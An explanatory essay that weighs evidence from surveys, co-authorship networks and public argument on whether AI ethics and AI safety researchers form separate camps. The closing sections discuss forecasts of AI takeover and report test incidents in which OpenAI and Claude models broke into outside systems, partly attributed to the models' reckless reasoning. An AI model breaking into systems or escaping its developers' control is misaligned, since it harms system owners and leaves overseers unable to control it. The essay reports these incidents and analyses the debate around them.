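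Respondents from outside the mostly Western group of countries worried more than those from within it about both unintended autonomous actions (an average of 3.28 out of 5, against 2.95) and discrimination (3.98 against 3.79). They worried more about 12 of the 14 harms listed. As in the UCL survey, worry about advanced AI and worry about a present harm rose together, though these figures are only group averages.

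Technical background made little difference to expectations of progress. Among respondents with experience training or developing AI, 71% expected technical change to speed up over the next 18 months, compared with 76% of those without it.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks 33 global risks, including AI, based on a survey of over 1,300 people. The respondents included people from government, business and academia, but they weren't chosen for their knowledge of AI. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th for the next two years and 5th for the next ten, which the World Economic Forum describes as the largest rise of any risk. Misinformation ranked 2nd for the next two years and 4th for the next ten.

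The same respondents therefore treated AI's harms as mostly a long-term matter and misinformation as a danger in both periods. In the ten-year ranking, misinformation, the near-term camp's subject, came just above adverse AI outcomes, the long-term camp's. But the category of adverse AI outcomes is vague, and the World Economic Forum suggests that respondents may have counted some of AI's harms under other headings, such as misinformation or armed conflict. Its rank of 30th out of 33 also shows only that respondents considered most other risks worse, not that they thought this one was small.

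For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed about 500 elected county, town and city officials in spring 2022 and about 500 in May and June 2023. They note that earlier surveys of US officials covered particular subjects such as autonomous vehicles. Local officials aren't AI experts, and 52% said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, so their answers are evidence about the views of people whom experts advise.

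Of the officials surveyed, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, and 69% expected it to increase misinformation. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The surveillance figure combines both waves of the survey. If it also holds for the 2023 respondents alone, at least 38% of them expected both more surveillance by 2050 and a negative overall effect by 2100. Many officials were thus pessimistic about both a familiar harm and the distant future, though a negative effect by 2100 could be much milder than a catastrophe.

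Democratic and Republican officials mostly expected similar risks and benefits from AI, but disagreed about what the government should do. In 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted it to regulate AI. Democrats were also more likely to support safety and fairness rules, and bias checks for hiring software.

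## Evidence from publications, institutions and public argument

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly publish with colleagues in their own field, and many work in different institutions. This could explain why the near-term and long-term camps look so distinct from outside, even though many experts say in surveys that they worry about both kinds of risk.

### Who writes papers with whom

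Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the papers using 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". A language model removed papers that contained one of the terms but were mainly about something else. Of the 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics that remained, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both.

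Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, and linked those who had written one together. They report that 83.1% of the links joined two people in the same field. Given the sizes of the groups, the figure would have been about 50% if authors had chosen their co-authors without regard to field.

The 83.1% probably exaggerates the separation, because the papers that link authors to each other also determine each author's field. When two people write a paper about jailbreaking, it counts towards a safety label for both of them. An author with only safety papers can't have co-written a paper with an author who has only ethics papers, since that paper would have to belong to both fields. Roytburg and Miller checked their result against networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling also removes this built-in agreement between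 labels and links, so the check doesn't correct for it.

About 51% of the authors in the network had used both vocabularies, while 27% had published only on safety and 22% only on ethics. Someone with a long list of safety papers counts as mixed after using a single ethics term. But the published percentages are exactly consistent with each other if Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to the nearer field. If they did, many of the links counted as "within" a field involve people who have worked on both.

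The two fields also don't match the near-term and long-term camps. Roytburg and Miller gave their language model a paper on making chatbots produce less harmful content as an example of safety research, though that work deals with current systems and has immediate effects. Sorting by vocabulary can separate people who study the same problem. Roytburg and Miller point out that both fields try to make AI systems less opaque, but ethics researchers tend to call this transparency, while safety researchers tend to call it interpretability.

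To see who connects the fields, Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers.

| | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains that run through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs no more than five links apart | 16.9% | 21.5% |

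The best-connected 1% of authors is about 46 people, and Roytburg and Miller conclude that exchange between the fields depends on a handful of brokers. But those 46 people would appear in almost as many of the co-authorship chains between the fields if the field labels were random. Most of the dependence therefore comes from how scientists generally collaborate, since a few prolific authors with many co-authors connect almost any two groups.

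The bottom row is better evidence of a divide, because it shows that safety and ethics researchers are further apart than expected by chance. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are within five links of each other, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. The share for ethics pairs is lower even than the share for safety–ethics pairs. Safety researchers therefore fit the image of a tight-knit group better than ethics researchers, who have few links even to one another.

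Co-authorship doesn't show whether people read and cite work from the other field. Roytburg and Miller chose not to study citations, which they consider a noisier signal. Someone may learn a lot from a paper on algorithmic fairness without meeting its authors, so a co-authorship network measures working relationships better than it measures the exchange of ideas.

### What safety papers study and how the field grew

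Much of what researchers call AI safety is not about extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed references from 11 influential papers. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and found 2,783 papers. They kept 383 after reading them.

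Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted AI safety papers into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example when a classifier makes mistakes because its input is corrupted. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. The two researchers argue that equating AI safety with existential risk may exclude people who come to the field for other reasons. They also suggest that dividing the research into near-term and long-term problems oversimplifies it.

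The review supports the first of these points better than the second. A search for "robust" will find papers by engineers who work on robustness, many of whom may not identify with any camp. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out most preprints and the web forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the long-term camp's discussion takes place. Their results show that "AI safety" covers much more than the long-term camp, which is a reason not to estimate that camp's size by counting safety papers.

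The long-term camp has a more specific history. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, trace it to three ideas: existential risk, AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of using money and careers that do the most good. They describe four means by which these ideas spread:

- careers advice and web forums
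- forecasts of AI progress
- research papers
- prize competitions

Some of the evidence about the two camps comes from these same institutions. Brundage's 2017 definitions of short-term and long-term policy appeared in a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, and Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI. Their involvement helps explain why researchers have asked experts about extinction far more carefully than about bias, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

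Institutions can keep communities apart even when their members agree about the facts. Suppose two students both think that AI systems discriminate today and might escape human control in the future. One wins a fellowship in AI safety, and the other joins a university group that studies algorithmic fairness. Five years later they have different colleagues, use different terms and need different people's approval to get a job. Each may know the other's field mainly from arguments on social media.

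The separation can also affect the quality of the work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. One likely loss is regular criticism from people who don't share their assumptions.

### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

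The best-known complaint against the long-term camp is that talk of extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller describe the result as "deferred justice", because society puts off fairness until it has dealt with speculative risks. They also describe a complaint against the near-term camp, that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a system.

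Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on racial and social bias in AI, makes a version of the distraction charge that is harder to answer. She founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google in 2020. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports her argument that the heads of AI companies market faulty, unreliable systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. She believes they want to avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control over the rules that should restrain it.

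Gebru's argument could hold even if the public worried about bias as much as ever. Companies would still benefit if legislators saw them as the only people who understand a uniquely dangerous technology.

A common reply, made in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, is that concern about one harm tends to increase concern about others. The survey evidence on researchers mostly supports this. In the UCL survey, for example, people who thought AGI was inevitable named privacy as their main worry more often than people who didn't. Some measures would also serve both camps. If a law let independent testers examine AI systems, they could look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities.

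Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments in which people saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of present harms or a benefit, and were then asked how worried they were about different risks. According to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, the three online experiments had over 10,000 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom.

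The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants were more concerned about these present harms than about extinction. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

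This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines drive other worries out of people's minds. But Hoes and Gilardi tested members of the public, not AI experts or legislators, and they measured concern just after a brief exposure. A person can become more worried about two things at once, but parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money. If extinction talk does harm, it probably does so by changing how institutions divide that time and money, which an experiment with headlines can't detect. A better test would track bills, grants and prosecutions before and after a burst of news about extinction.

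The experiment also does not test Gebru's main point, since capture depends on what companies persuade governments to do. To support it, she would need evidence that officials who accept the warnings treat the companies more leniently. They might instead be stricter, because an official who believes that a product could kill everyone has a strong reason to restrict its maker.

Campaigners have their own reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern about AI. They say that campaigns built around extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. Some of the team work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they have an interest in the result. If they are right, the long-term camp would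 gain support by talking about the near-term camp's subjects.

### Values, trust and who decides

Even if the two communities agreed on when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, they would still disagree about several things.

One disagreement is about what it means for AI to go wrong. Roytburg and Miller say that safety researchers often blame a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers ask whose values and interests the goal represents. If a surveillance system did exactly what a government wanted, someone who sees the problem as one of control would find little to fix, but someone who sees it as one of justice might consider the system worse than one that breaks down.

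They also differ over whom to help first. A person can put the worst-off first, or people alive now ahead of future generations, whatever they believe about how likely extinction is. The long-term camp can reply that extinction would kill the worst-off too, but this persuades only those who think the danger is real and that work on it can help.

Another disagreement is over who should make decisions about AI. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* relays a CNN interview in which Gebru argued that citizens should have a say in how companies develop and use AI. She worries that when governments treat AI mainly as a matter of national security, the decisions move out of public debate. Many in the long-term camp would share that concern, but someone who fears that a stolen model could cause a catastrophe may accept a good deal of secrecy. Gebru has reason to object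 to that secrecy even if the risk of theft is real.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who used to work with Google and co-founded Adaption, raises the same question about proposals to slow AI down. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, she says a few large companies would set the pace for everyone else, leading to unequal access. This objection would stand even if the slowdown made people safer. Supporters could answer by proposing to give the power to governments or an international body, but they would then need to persuade people who distrust those institutions too.

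The communities also disagree about who counts as an expert. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the real case against extinction warnings concerns their framing, not their probabilities. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complains about how the news media decide whose expertise matters. On this view, the media believe people in the industry too readily and ignore critics or treat them as token sceptics. A survey that asks for a probability may miss this objection, because a critic who thinks the question is misleading can refuse to answer or give a low number, and neither response explains why.

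We don't know how well these differences separate the camps, because surveys rarely measure them. People in the same camp may also disagree on these points. A safety researcher can distrust AI companies, and an ethics researcher can think that future generations matter as much as people alive today.

### Agreement between named opponents

Two works published in April 2025 became standard references for opposite views of AI's future. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet and expected its effects to spread over decades.

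Later that year, the two sides agreed in a joint article that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that the alignment problem is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should require more transparency from AI companies. They still disagreed about whether strong AGI is likely to come soon and how quickly AI will change the world.

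Narayanan and Kapoor hold very different beliefs about the future from Kokotajlo, but they support some of the same policies now. This is the reverse of two researchers sharing beliefs but choosing different work. They and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how fast AI will change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superintelligence don't commit them to Gebru's views on justice or on who should decide, so their agreement with Kokotajlo doesn't show that Gebru would support the same policies.

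### Warnings about the next few years

The name "long-term" is harder to defend now that some of the people it describes are warning about the next few years. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%.

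Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation the same week. According to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*, he wrote that he saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He thought AI might be able to fully automate AI research within several months, or that it might take several years.

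By November his warning was more specific. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within the next year was closer to 10% than 1%. He put the chance of superintelligence arriving in that time at about one in three if developers didn't slow down. If a takeover would require superintelligence, these figures imply that he sees a roughly 30% chance of a takeover if superintelligence arrives.

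Christiano is concerned with much more advanced AI and with uncertain and extreme effects, which is the usual long-term position on Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions. But he expects the danger to begin within months or years, so sorting people only by date would put him in the near-term camp with critics who consider his warning far-fetched.

These statements come from a few people, and reporters favour the most alarming ones. Constantin also cites Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, who wrote that more senior employees at AI companies tend to be more concerned. That is one employee's impression, and nobody has surveyed the companies' staff well enough to check it. Christiano is far more worried than most of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, though the panel was asked about mass deaths by 2030, and a takeover need not kill many people.

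The moral disagreement over future generations matters less if AI could cause human extinction soon. Nearly everyone who would die in an extinction within ten years is alive today, so people can think a 10% chance of it deserves attention without counting future generations. Someone who cares only about people now alive and still gives priority to biased algorithms must therefore doubt the estimate, doubt that anyone can reduce the risk, or put justice ahead of the number of lives saved.

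The critics' replies show several of these reasons. Gebru calls the claims of existential risk overblown. NDTV reports that Hooker doesn't consider extinction a credible risk and that her concerns include misinformation and AI agents with access to bank accounts. She asks why people focus on one future event instead of the evidence, and recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI once thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release. GPT-2 now seems harmless, so her example is a fair reason to doubt the companies' warnings, but a false alarm about a weak system is poor evidence about much stronger ones.

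Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, accepts part of Coxon's warning. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him as saying that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon. But Marcus found Coxon's account of dangerous thinking inside the two companies disturbing and plausible.

Distrust of AI companies, which many people associate with the near-term camp, is also common among people who fear extinction. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. According to Constantin, Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Gebru could accept both criticisms and still object that they exaggerate how powerful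 the companies' products are.

Even with such short forecasts, time may not settle the disagreement soon. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover within the year at about 10%, while his critics are almost certain there won't be one. A year without a takeover should therefore move a neutral observer only slightly towards the critics. Whether superintelligence arrives would be more informative, but Christiano also thinks that, more likely than not, it won't arrive within the year.

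### One set of incidents, two descriptions

Both camps can cite recent failures of AI systems as evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own Claude models during tests. To Coxon and Hubinger, such incidents look like early signs of a possible catastrophe.

Some security specialists see a more familiar problem. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* quotes Artem Dinaburg of the company Trail of Bits, who says the incidents so far have generally been security incidents. Dinaburg doesn't predict the future and admits that alignment looks harder than his work. But he thinks better security may be the more achievable first step if the immediate problem is AI agents accessing systems they shouldn't. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne is less reassured, because thousands of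 agents working together may get through defences designed against human attackers.

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as failures of operations more than of alignment, because staff had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. After finding a fourth incident, it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Both explanations can be true, because the mistake gave the models internet access and these tendencies affected how they used it.

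Gebru describes the systems that deserve attention as faulty products causing harm today. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers fits that description, and it has also escaped its developers' control. David Krueger, who heads a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, connects present harm and loss of control in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He says that people are already handing decisions to AI, including decisions about whom to kill in war, and that they give it more power as it automates more of the economy.

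Over 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Trail of Bits and HackerOne, signed an open letter from OpenAI calling for collective work on cyberdefence. They could sign without agreeing on whether the break-ins were a warning of extinction or an ordinary security failure.
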